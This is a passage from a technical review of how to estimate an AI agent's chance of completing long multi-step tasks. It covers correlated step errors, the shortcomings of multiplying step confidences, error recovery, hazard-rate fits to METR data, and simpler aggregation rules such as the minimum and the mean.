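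Wang and colleagues sort the evidence by whether it can support a causal claim. They give most weight to an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), in which Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, then inserted wrong earlier outputs into their records and found that later accuracy fell. They also accept a comparison of repeated runs on Toolathlon, a set of tool-using tasks. With the model and task held fixed, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the expected path if the previous call had. Other findings are only observational. For instance, the coding agent SWE-agent, running on GPT-4, eventually made 90.5% of its edits successfully, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. This drop may have occurred simply because hard edits are more likely to fail on every attempt.

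Labelling rules can add to the correlation. Under the rules that Fan and colleagues used, one uncorrected mistake makes a string of steps count as wrong. Labelling only the original mistake would give a higher marginal accuracy and less correlation in the same runs.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of how reliably agents complete long tasks, argues that positively correlated errors make failure exponentially more likely than independent errors do. If each step fails with probability ε and failures have a correlation ρ above zero, it claims, the chance that a task of T steps fails is at least proportional to ε × e^(ρT). This cannot be right for fixed step accuracies, because the chance that at least one step fails never exceeds the sum of the failure rates, T × ε, however the steps are correlated. The exponential expression also exceeds 1 for any sufficiently long task, which is impossible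 for a probability.

The disagreement seems to come from which step accuracy is held fixed. *Beyond pass@1* infers correlation from its finding that reliability falls faster than in proportion to a task's duration. Falling step accuracy would also explain that, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models do not keep a constant accuracy over long tasks. An agent that gets 97% of steps right on clean inputs will do worse on later steps when it works from its own flawed record. Compared with staying at 97%, this carry-over lowers its chance of completing the task, especially if it might otherwise have repaired the first mistake. But if the marginal accuracy of each step already includes the effect of earlier mistakes, multiplying those accuracies underestimates the chance that the whole task succeeds.

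### Steps that share a context

A third cause of correlation is that an agent's steps all depend on the same text. If the passenger's message gives an ambiguous date, the flight search, the fee and the change itself can all be wrong for that reason, even if no error carries over from one step to the next.

Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of a shared context by joining questions into chains of four, drawn from either GSM8K (school mathematics) or TriviaQA (general knowledge). Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, answered each chain either in one continuous context or with a separate context for each question. Because the questions were unrelated, only the shared context could link the results. Each of the four combinations of dataset and context setup had 150 chains.

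| Condition | Average correlation between step errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, shared context | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| Mathematics, separate contexts | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| General knowledge, shared context | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| General knowledge, separate contexts | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

Only the mathematics chains in a shared context had a clearly positive correlation. All four answers were right in 42.0% of those chains, while the product of the step accuracies was 37.2%. With separate contexts, the product was 39.2% and the true figure 38.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 150 chains. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that the model may reuse its reasoning from one problem on the next. However, the interval for the correlation barely excludes zero, and they tested four conditions without correcting for the number of tests.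 The experiment gives little reason to think that a shared context matters much when the steps are otherwise unrelated, but the steps in an agent's task are usually related.

### Prefix coupling

The chance that a long run is error-free depends on how often each step succeeds in runs that have had no error so far, and correlations between pairs of steps do not determine this. Lin and colleagues measure the link between a step's success and earlier success with prefix coupling, the correlation between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, any two steps have a correlation of 0.034, but the prefix coupling at step 21 is 0.12, because 20 successes are much stronger evidence of an easy task than one.

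Their Proposition 2 converts this correlation into an error in the product. For step k, let pₖ be its marginal success probability, qₖ its conditional success probability, ρₖ its prefix coupling, and Rₖ₋₁ the chance that the first k − 1 steps are all correct. Then

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

This follows from the two-step formula when all the earlier steps are treated as a single step that succeeds with probability Rₖ₋₁. The formula then gives the chance that the earlier steps and step k are all correct. Dividing by Rₖ₋₁ gives qₖ, and subtracting pₖ leaves the expression above. For the fee calculation that follows the fare-rules lookup, the right-hand side is 0.58 × 0.30 × 0.23, or 0.04, the difference between the conditional probability of 0.94 and the marginal probability of 0.90.

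The rest of the proof turns the product of the marginal probabilities into the exact chain-rule product by swapping one factor at a time. With three steps, the marginal product is p₁p₂p₃ and the exact chance is p₁q₂q₃, since nothing comes before the first step. Replacing p₂ with q₂ changes the result by p₁(q₂ − p₂)p₃. Replacing p₃ with q₃ then changes it by p₁q₂(q₃ − p₃). The two changes add up to the whole gap. In general, if R is the chance that all T steps are correct,

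R − p₁p₂…p_T = the sum, over k from 2 to T, of (q₁…qₖ₋₁) × (qₖ − pₖ) × (pₖ₊₁…p_T)

The probabilities that multiply each difference are at most 1, so the gap is at most the sum of the absolute differences |qₖ − pₖ|. If the prefix coupling is never negative, no term is negative, so the product is never too high.

This limit on the gap is useful for short runs but soon becomes useless for longer ones. The factor √((1 − R) / R) is 0.33 when 90% of runs are still error-free, 1 when half are, and 3 when only 10% are. Lin and colleagues work out a case with 20 steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9 if no earlier step has failed. If the prefix coupling is the same at every step, the limit is 7.97 times that coupling. The limit reaches 1 at a coupling of about 0.13, where it is no longer informative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

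The limit can exceed 1, which makes it uninformative, even when the true gap is modest. For the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the limit is 0.29 and the true gap is 0.13 at 20 steps, but at 50 steps the limit is 1.3 and the true gap is 0.23. The limit is loose because it leaves out the small factors that multiply the differences, and those factors shrink as runs get longer. The exact sum is valid at any length, but it requires qₖ at every step, and an engineer with enough labelled runs to estimate those values can usually count the error-free runs directly.

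### Measurements on household tasks

Lin and colleagues found no earlier direct measurements of this dependence in agents in the literature they surveyed. They made their own on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts and Llama-3.1-8B made 416 on the same 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps per attempt. Each model played each game three or four times on average, with some randomness in its choices. Qwen succeeded in 51.4% of attempts and Llama in 31.7%.

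ALFWorld includes a hand-coded expert planner that can work out the rest of the solution from any position, so the length of its remaining plan shows how far the agent is from finishing. Lin and colleagues used three definitions of a correct step. The most lenient accepts any step that does not lengthen the remaining plan, another accepts any action that was admissible in the simulation, and the strictest requires progress towards the goal. The table gives the prefix coupling within games, with 95% intervals.

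| A step is correct if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| does not lengthen the plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| is an admissible action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| makes strict progress | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The coupling is clearly positive for both models under the two stricter definitions of a correct step. Under the lenient definition it is close to zero, and Llama's interval includes zero. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the label, which about 96% of steps pass, leaving too few failures to reveal much. How correlated this agent's steps are therefore depends on what counts as a correct step.

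Even weak coupling between steps adds up over a long run. For Qwen under the lenient definition, the product of the marginal step accuracies at step 20 was 0.490, while the realised chance that every step so far was correct was 0.622. At step 50, the product was 0.139 and the realised chance was 0.274, nearly twice as high. The gaps stayed within the limits that Proposition 2 sets, which were 0.233 at step 20 and 0.757 at step 50, though the second limit is so loose that it is nearly useless. The product was too low at every length beyond the first few steps, as the proposition predicts when the coupling is positive.

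These results come from one simulated environment and two fairly small models. The labels also depend on how the planner measures progress, which may penalise an agent for a sensible detour. Llama's figures leave out 3 of its 16 batches of attempts, which the researchers abandoned when the planner took more than two minutes to respond. The coupling may differ considerably in size for stronger agents or in other environments, but its direction is consistent with all three causes of correlation.

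### Separating difficulty from carry-over

Having an agent play the same game several times can separate the effect of the game's difficulty from the effect of what happens during a run. Suppose an agent plays one game four times and makes an early mistake in two of the runs. The game is equally hard in all four, so if later steps go worse in the two runs with a mistake, difficulty cannot be the reason. Comparing runs only with others of the same game, then combining the comparisons across games, isolates the correlation that arises within runs.

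In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, this comparison would show no correlation, because all of the correlation in that example comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Among repeated attempts at a hard task, those that got through 20 steps without error would do no better at step 21 than the others.

Under the lenient definition, Qwen's coupling was 0.079 when Lin and colleagues pooled all the games and 0.035 within games, so differences between games seem to account for about half of the pooled figure. The rest reflects events within the runs, which Lin and colleagues attribute to error propagation. But the comparison can't show exactly what those events were. For example, an agent that chooses a poor plan at the start may make several mistakes that follow from the plan, without any of them causing the next.

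Repeated runs of a task can give some evidence of correlated errors even without step labels. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, meaning that the model always solved the task or always failed it. If the runs were independent, about 60% would have been unanimous. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, two runs of the same 20-step task agree 72% of the time, compared with 50% for two runs of unrelated tasks.

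Zhao uses this agreement to test whether hazards change within a task. If the hazard is constant, two independent runs of a task carry the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long. In the mixture, the chance that two runs of a 20-step task both succeed is 0.35, the same as the chance that one run gets through 40 steps. If hazards fall as a task goes on, later steps are safer, so one run must be more than twice as long to be as risky as two. If hazards rise, it can be less than twice as long.

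Zhao applied the test to METR's data and found no model for which the results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results pointed to a rising hazard. Zhao compared runs started at different times, because runs launched together might fail together for technical reasons and make the hazard appear to rise. In the second release, this comparison was possible for five of the strongest models, and the results for three of them also pointed to a rising hazard. But the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on.

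The test also rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, such as the spread of difficulty being the same for short and long tasks. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs for it. Zhao suggests settling the question by running agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths. METR's data do not include such runs.

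## Why the product becomes uninformative on long tasks

Correlated errors make the product wrong even when an engineer knows every step's true success rate. In practice, a monitor usually has only the agent's stated confidences, and multiplying them magnifies any inaccuracy in them. The product also keeps falling no matter what the agent learns, so on a long task it can end up measuring little more than the number of steps.

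### Small errors in confidence compound

Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.98 at every step, but each step is right only 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| Steps | Product of stated confidences | True chance that every step is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 22 |

When an agent's stated confidence is 0.98 per step and its actual success rate is 0.95, the error is small for a single step but compounds over a long task. Each step multiplies the ratio of predicted to actual success by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so the ratio grows exponentially. The gap in percentage points peaks at 33 around step 30 and then shrinks, because both rates approach zero. A measure based on absolute gaps, such as the expected calibration error, can therefore improve on very long tasks while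 the product becomes less useful. At 100 steps, the product implies about one success in 8, but the agent would succeed about once in 170 attempts.

Underconfidence also compounds. If each of 50 independent steps has a 0.95 chance of success but the agent states 0.92, the product is 0.015, about a fifth of the true figure of 0.077.

The product of 50 step probabilities stays within 10% of the true value only if their average error is below about 0.2 percentage points. Measuring a 95% success rate that precisely takes about 12,000 labelled steps, more than the number of human-labelled steps in *AgentProcessBench*, and the sampling error is still as large as the error allowed.

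Lin and colleagues measured the compounding on the four-question chains they built to study shared contexts. Qwen2.5-32B stated average confidences between 0.90 and 0.98 but got 73% to 79% of the questions right. The table compares the calibration error for single questions with the error of the product for whole chains. The last column is for a fitted rule, a logistic regression that predicts a chain's success from the mean, minimum, maximum, product and number of its confidences.

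| Condition | Error, single questions | Chains entirely right | Error, product | Error, fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, shared context | 0.175 | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| Mathematics, separate contexts | 0.184 | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| General knowledge, shared context | 0.159 | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| General knowledge, separate contexts | 0.203 | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.175 |

Over only four steps, multiplying the step confidences made the calibration error 2.3 to 2.9 times as large. The product gave chains an average chance of 65% to 91% of being entirely correct, but only 29% to 42% were. The fitted rule removed most of the error without modeling how the questions depend on one another, which suggests that overconfidence caused most of it. But the rule learned from the results of other chains, and a rule that always gave the average success rate would also be well calibrated,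 so the comparison doesn't show that the fitted rule could identify the chains that went wrong.

### Two errors that can cancel

The product's error splits exactly into two parts. Let C be the product of the stated confidences, P the product of the steps' marginal success probabilities, and R the chance that every step is right. Lin and colleagues add and subtract P to get

C − R = (C − P) − (R − P)

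The confidence term, C − P, is positive if the agent is overconfident in its steps and negative if it is underconfident. The dependence term, R − P, is the gap that Proposition 2 describes. It is positive if errors tend to occur in the same runs, and because it is subtracted, it then lowers the product's error.

For the mathematics chains in a shared context, C averaged 0.840, P was 0.372 and R was 0.420. The confidence term was therefore +0.468 and the dependence term +0.048, which leaves an overstatement of 0.420. The overstatement would have been slightly larger without the correlation between errors. Lin and colleagues conclude that positive dependence cannot explain a product that is far too high, so anyone who finds such a product should check the step confidences first.

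Dependence was small in that experiment because the questions were unrelated and there were only four. Its effect can grow on longer tasks. Suppose the agent states a confidence of 0.98 at every step in the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, where the average step accuracy is 95%.

| Steps | C | P | R | Confidence term | Dependence term | Error of the product (C − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
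| 20 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.48 | +0.31 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.31 | +0.29 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.18 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.05 |

The agent is the same in every row, but the product is much too high at 20 steps and too low at 100. It happens to be exactly right at around 68 steps, so an engineer who tested the rule only on tasks of that length would find no error and would be misled about every other length.

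In the household simulation ALFWorld, both terms pushed the product below the real chance of an error-free run, because errors were positively dependent and the agents understated their confidence in each step. Qwen3.5-9B's average stated confidence was below the share of correct steps at all 50 step numbers, by 0.225 early in a run and 0.311 late. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gaps were 0.107 and 0.133. Since about 96% of steps were correct under the lenient definition, Qwen's average confidence early in a run must have been about 0.74. At a steady 0.74, the product falls to 0.05 after ten steps and 0.002 after twenty, while the real chance of having made no error by step twenty was 0.622.

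So the same rule overstated success on the question chains and understated the chance of an error-free run on the household tasks. The chains and the household runs used different models, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference. The definition of a correct step also matters, because under a stricter one fewer steps would count as correct and the same stated confidences would look less underconfident.

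The confidence term can be nonzero even when every step is perfectly calibrated, because the average product depends partly on how an agent's confidences vary together over a run, which step calibration does not limit. In the mixture, an agent that cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones is perfectly calibrated if it states 0.95 at each step, and its product for 20 steps is 0.36. An agent that can tell them apart is also perfectly calibrated if it states 0.99 at each step of easy tasks and 0.91 at each step of hard ones. Its products are 0.82 and 0.15, which average 0.48, the true success rate, so its confidence term is +0.13 and exactly cancels the dependence term.

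### The product can only fall

A passenger's "yes" to a proposed flight change is evidence that the agent's earlier steps were right, but a running product of step confidences cannot rise to reflect it. On a long task with many such checks, the product increasingly understates how confident the agent should be.

Suppose a task has ten stages, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. With no checks, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.60, and so is the product. Now suppose the agent checks its work after each stage, and catches and repairs four out of five mistakes. Each stage is then right 99% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 90% of the time. But the log now contains ten more steps. If the agent gives each check a confidence of 0.98, the product drops from 0.60 to 0.49, even though the real success rate has risen by 30 points. The repairs would lower the product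 further.

Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can look things up, ask the user to clarify and request confirmation, and that its uncertainty should go down when these actions succeed. They find that most existing rules for combining steps model how uncertainty spreads from step to step, but not how an agent can reduce it.

A running product also cannot stay calibrated as a forecast of the final result throughout a run. Suppose 60% of a set of equally long runs succeed. A calibrated forecast must average 0.60 over those runs at every step. If every confidence is below 1, the running product falls at each step, so its average can equal 0.60 at one step at most. It is too high before that step and too low after it. Lin and colleagues saw this pattern on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, where the running product began far above the success rate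 and ended below it.

The running product is uninformative partly because it estimates only the chance that the steps so far are right and leaves out the risk in the remaining steps. A monitor could include factors for those steps if it were given their number, but in most agent tasks nobody knows how many remain until the run is over.

### Counting steps

The logarithm of the product equals the number of steps times the average logarithm of the step confidences. If an agent's average confidence is much the same on every run, the product depends almost entirely on the number of steps. A ten-step run with a confidence of 0.95 at every step has a product of 0.60, and a thirty-step run with 0.98 at every step has a product of 0.55. The shorter run ranks higher, although the agent was less sure of each step.

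If an agent states the same confidence at every step, an alarm set on the product depends only on the number of steps taken. At a stated confidence of 0.98, an alarm that sounds when the product drops below 0.5 will sound at step 35 of every run that lasts that long. At 0.99, it will sound at step 69.

Lin and colleagues tested how much the product adds to a count of steps by comparing it with a step-index baseline, a logistic regression that predicts success only from the number of steps taken so far. They scored both after every step of every run. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions by searching for articles, with a limit of six steps, and succeeded on 65.7%.

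| Runs | Product, AUROC | Step-index baseline, AUROC | Product, calibration error | Step-index baseline, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.630 | 0.562 | 0.084 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.193 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.662 | 0.768 | 0.093 | 0.009 |

The product's AUROC of 0.732 is lower than the 0.755 of a baseline that only counts steps. For Qwen on ALFWorld, the difference in ranking is within the noise. For Llama, the product ranks runs clearly worse than the step count does, so including the confidences seems to have made the count less useful. The calibration columns favor the baseline, because it learned typical success rates from other runs, while the product was not fitted to anything. The ranking columns are a fairer comparison, because the baseline only has to learn that later steps are associated with failure.

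HotpotQA gave the opposite result. The runs averaged 3.2 steps, and 201 of the 300 took exactly three, so the number of steps could do little to distinguish them. The product ranked runs better than the baseline, and the difference remained significant after correction for the twelve comparisons in the analysis. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose runs averaged 2.7 steps, the baseline's AUROC fell to chance (0.495), and the product again ranked better. The product's calibration error, however, was more than 0.2 worse than the baseline's. The stated confidences therefore carry some information on short tasks, while a simple step count matches or beats them on long ones. But the long-run results come from only two small models, both tested on the same simulated household tasks.

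Comparing runs only at the same step number would show how much information the product adds to the step count. The step-count baseline would score exactly 0.5 there, so anything the product scored above 0.5 would come from the confidences.

A step count predicts failure on ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing ones continue until the budget runs out. On other tasks, the count can be misleading. Earlier work on coding agents found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), which compares 19 agents, suggests that much of this difference arises because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and the failed ones 39.6. At those average lengths, with a confidence of 0.98 at every step, the product would be 0.41 for the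 successful agents and 0.45 for the failed ones.

The stronger agents also spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation, such as running tests, compared with 12% to 19% for the weaker ones. A rule that lowers the confidence estimate with every step therefore penalises an agent for checking its work.

Using the final length of a run can make any estimate look better than it is. Lin and colleagues fitted a second baseline that used each run's final length. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.645, higher than the product's. But 77.1% of the three-step runs had succeeded, compared with only 13.3% of those that reached the limit, so the final length partly revealed the outcome. A monitor can't know that length while the agent is working. A product calculated over complete runs of different lengths benefits from the same information, so studies that report that a product predicts success well may overstate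 its performance.

### Recovering from errors

If an agent makes a mistake on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes at no cost, the chance that a task of n steps ends without an unrepaired mistake is

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

provided the steps are independent. With an error rate of 5% over 50 steps, the chance is 0.08 if the agent repairs nothing, 0.28 if it repairs half its mistakes, and 0.78 if it repairs nine in ten. Multiplying accurate step confidences gives 0.08 in all three cases. On long tasks, then, how well an agent recovers can matter more than how seldom it errs, and step confidences don't measure it.

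In the ALFWorld runs, "at no cost" is far from true. Lin and colleagues had an exact label for every step, so they could find the first wrong step in each run and track what happened next.

| After the first wrong step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one wrong step | 201 of 512 | 258 of 416 |
| Average position of the first one, as a share of the run | 35% | 20% |
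| Average confidence stated at that step | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Agent later gets back to where it was before the error | 60% | 63% |
| Task succeeds | 10% | 8% |

An agent has recovered from an error when the expert planner's remaining route to the goal is back to its length before the error. The agents recovered in about six cases out of ten, but at most one run in ten then succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited step budget, since steps used to undo the damage are no longer available for the task. When the first error came early, only 3% of Qwen's runs and 6% of Llama's succeeded. Runs with late errors seemed to succeed more often, but the evidence is weak because there were only 18 such runs for Qwen and 11 for Llama.

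Neither model was noticeably less confident when it first went wrong than it was on average early in a run. Llama's stated confidence at its first error was 0.84, and its early average must have been about 0.85. Qwen's was 0.86, higher than its early average of about 0.74. So although the first error in effect decided the run, it lowers the product hardly more than an ordinary step does.

These figures also show that a run's success is not equivalent to having no wrong steps. A few runs succeeded despite a wrong step. Among runs with no wrong step, only about 78% of Qwen's and about 71% of Llama's succeeded, because under the lenient definition an agent can wander until it uses up its 50 steps without making a wrong move.

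In other settings, agents more often succeed despite errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one error in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful runs by agents that search for and combine sources. For command-line coding agents, *Failure as a Process* (2026) concludes that successful and failed runs differ less in whether the agent makes an error than in whether it recovers. Visible signs of error appeared at similar rates in both kinds of run, but the agent responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

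Recovery rates also depend on the definition of recovery. Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered only if it goes on to solve the task, because an agent can return to correct steps and still fail. By that standard, the household agents recovered in 10% and 8% of cases. By the planner's standard, the rate was about 60%. Using 0.6 as r in the formula would predict far more successes than the agents achieved.

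Failed runs often contain evidence that should have lowered confidence. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A product of stated confidences reflects such evidence only if an agent notices it and lowers its confidence.

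Many failed runs also continue long after recovery has become impossible. In *Failure as a Process*, only 18% of failed runs ended shortly after that point. The product keeps falling during the remaining steps, so its strongest warning comes too late to act on. Those late, low values still raise an AUROC calculated over all steps.

### Does success decay exponentially with length?

If each step multiplies the probability of success by the same constant factor, that probability decays exponentially with the length of the task. Researchers can test this prediction directly against data on real agents, regardless of the confidences the agents state.

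Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task explains AI agents' success rates well in METR's data on research and engineering tasks. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

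The same assumption of a constant hazard predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the agents failed on short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts.

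In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relies on a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter to the exponential. With h for the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two values of k give very different pictures:

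| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 6-minute task | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

Across tasks, success seems to fall more slowly than exponentially at the long end. The curve is much less certain where success rates are highest. METR fits a log-logistic curve, which matches the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is twenty times as long as the Weibull's. The data are not enough to determine which curve is right, and many practical uses need 99% reliability.

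But as Zhao proved, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce the same curve, so the curve doesn't show what happens within one task. According to Zhao, a log-logistic curve is compatible with a constant hazard in every task if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's 50% horizons are four to six times its 80% horizons, so they meet this condition. In a simulation where the hazard was constant within each task, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, which would have looked like strong evidence for a falling hazard.

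In Zhao's fits, however, 15 of the 32 models in METR's first data release fail the check. Their curves are too steep to be mixtures of constant hazards, which under Zhao's assumptions implies that the hazard rises within a task. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 fail by only a small margin. In the second release, one of 20 models fails. Zhao gives no confidence intervals for the slopes.

Repeated runs, which can reveal the hazard within tasks, also suggest that it does not fall. Merlet Echavarría (2026), another reply that Zhao discusses, used METR's data to estimate the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. If the hazard were constant, this length would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, by the reasoning Zhao applied to pairs of runs. On average, the ordinary horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model that corresponds to a rising hazard,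 though Merlet Echavarría interprets it only as a gap in reliability.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes, a ratio of almost 14. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 4 hours 40 minutes. But METR (2026) says that even its enlarged set of tasks contains relatively few that the latest models cannot do, so estimates of such long horizons rest on few tasks.

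The averages in *Beyond pass@1* are also hard to reconcile with a steady exponential decline. Across ten models, success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. *Beyond pass@1* describes the first drop as steeper than independent steps would predict for most models. The decline then slows and stops, whereas an exponential decline would continue. Differences in difficulty between the groups of tasks could produce either pattern.

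Almost all of this evidence measures length in human time, whereas a product adds a factor for each step the agent takes. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. The extra steps don't change the task's length in human time. So even if an agent's risk were constant per human-minute on METR's scale, it would not be constant per logged step, and this would not justify multiplying a constant confidence over the steps of a run.

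## Taking the minimum, the mean or the last step

The product falls with every step, so it depends heavily on the length of the run. Four simpler rules avoid multiplying. Three take a single step's confidence as the whole-task confidence, and the fourth takes the average. The table applies them to the flight change, whose five step confidences are 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.95.

| Rule | Whole-task confidence | Assumption about failure | Flight change |
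|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The lowest step confidence | The weakest step decides the result | 0.90 |
| Mean | The average step confidence | Errors at single steps average out | 0.95 |
| Last step | The final step confidence | The end of the run reflects everything before it | 0.95 |
| First step | The opening step confidence | The opening choice settles the rest | 0.97 |
| Product | All step confidences multiplied | Every step must succeed, independently | 0.77 |

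On the same five numbers, the first-step rule implies 3 failures in 100 requests and the product implies 23.

### What the rules estimate

If every step has to succeed and each step's confidence matches its success rate, the task's chance of success is at most the lowest confidence. Of the four simple rules, the minimum equals this limit, and the other three are never below it and usually above it.

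Zhang and colleagues call the minimum a conservative substitute for the product, but it is never lower than the product. The two rules are more useful together, because the task's true chance of success lies between them if earlier successes never make a later one less likely. That range is 0.77 to 0.90 for the flight change, but 0.36 to 0.95 for twenty steps at 0.95 each, which is too wide to help.

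The mean of calibrated step confidences estimates the share of steps that are correct. A mean of 0.95 over twenty steps implies one wrong step per run on average. Whether the task still succeeds depends on which step is wrong and whether the agent corrects it, and the mean contains no information about either.

The meaning of the last step's confidence depends on how the agent interprets the question. If the agent rates only its final action, 0.95 is the chance that the change goes through as requested, whatever happened to the fee. If it rates the state of the whole task, its answer is already a whole-task confidence and needs no further combining. Prompts often don't specify which rating they want. Matsnev, for example, asks for "your confidence level" after each action without saying what the confidence is about.

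### Runs that break each rule

Suppose an agent takes fifty independent steps that must all succeed. Its confidence is 0.99 in 49 of them and 0.10 in the other, and all these figures are accurate. The mean is 0.97, but the chance of success is 6%. A run with 0.96 at every step has a lower mean but a 13% chance of success, so the mean ranks the two runs in the wrong order. One bad step affects the mean less in a longer run; in a five-step run, the same step would lower it to 0.81.

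The minimum catches a single bad step but misses risk spread over many steps. If steps are independent, a run of twenty steps at 0.95 has a 36% chance of every step succeeding, while a run with one step at 0.93 and nineteen at 0.999 has a 91% chance, even though its minimum is lower.

When confidences are noisy, the minimum also tends to fall as runs get longer, which makes longer runs look riskier even if they aren't. If an agent has a 5% chance at each step of reporting 0.7 because of noise, and otherwise reports 0.95, the minimum is 0.7 in 23% of five-step runs and 92% of fifty-step runs.

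The last-step rule can miss an earlier mistake. Suppose the agent misreads the fare class and changes a basic economy ticket, which the airline forbids but the booking system allows. When the confirmation comes back, the agent can reasonably be 0.99 sure that its final call worked, even though the task has failed. The confirmation is evidence that the system accepted the change, but not that the passenger was entitled to it.

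The first-step rule suits tasks in which the agent commits early, for example by choosing a plan it can't later abandon. In customer service, the first action is often trivial. Bouchard and Chauhan note that on *τ²-Bench* it is usually a message to the user, and confidence in a request for a customer number is a poor predictor of whether the fee calculation three steps later is correct. Matsnev, however, uses the first step for a separate score of the agent's doubt about whether the request is complete, because missing details tend to be most apparent there.

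### One formula for all the rules

Oh and colleagues show that these rules are special cases of one expression. They start with a model that reasons through a problem in T steps without receiving any outside information. Let U₀ be the uncertainty in the question and U₁ to U_T the uncertainties of the steps, each given the steps before it. If uncertainty is entropy or a negative log probability, the total is a sum, and three successively smaller quantities follow from it:

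U₀ + U₁ + … + U_T ≥ U₁ + … + U_T ≥ max(U₁, …, U_T) ≥ w₁U₁ + … + w_T U_T

The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. Uncertainties are never negative, so leaving out the question's uncertainty cannot raise the total, and the sum over steps is at least as large as its largest term. That term is at least as large as any weighted average of the terms. Equal weights of 1/T give the mean, and putting all the weight on the last or first step gives the last-step or first-step rule.

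For the flight change, taking the negative logarithm of each step confidence as its uncertainty gives a sum of 0.26, a maximum of 0.105, a mean of 0.052, a last-step value of 0.051 and a first-step value of 0.030. Converting these back into confidences gives 0.77, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.97, the same as in the table. (The mean becomes a geometric mean, which here rounds to the same figure.)

Each simplification in the chain discards some uncertainty, but this does not show which rule ranks runs best. A rule that discards more can still separate successes from failures better if what it discards is mostly noise. These rules also omit the uncertainty that an agent's observations add.

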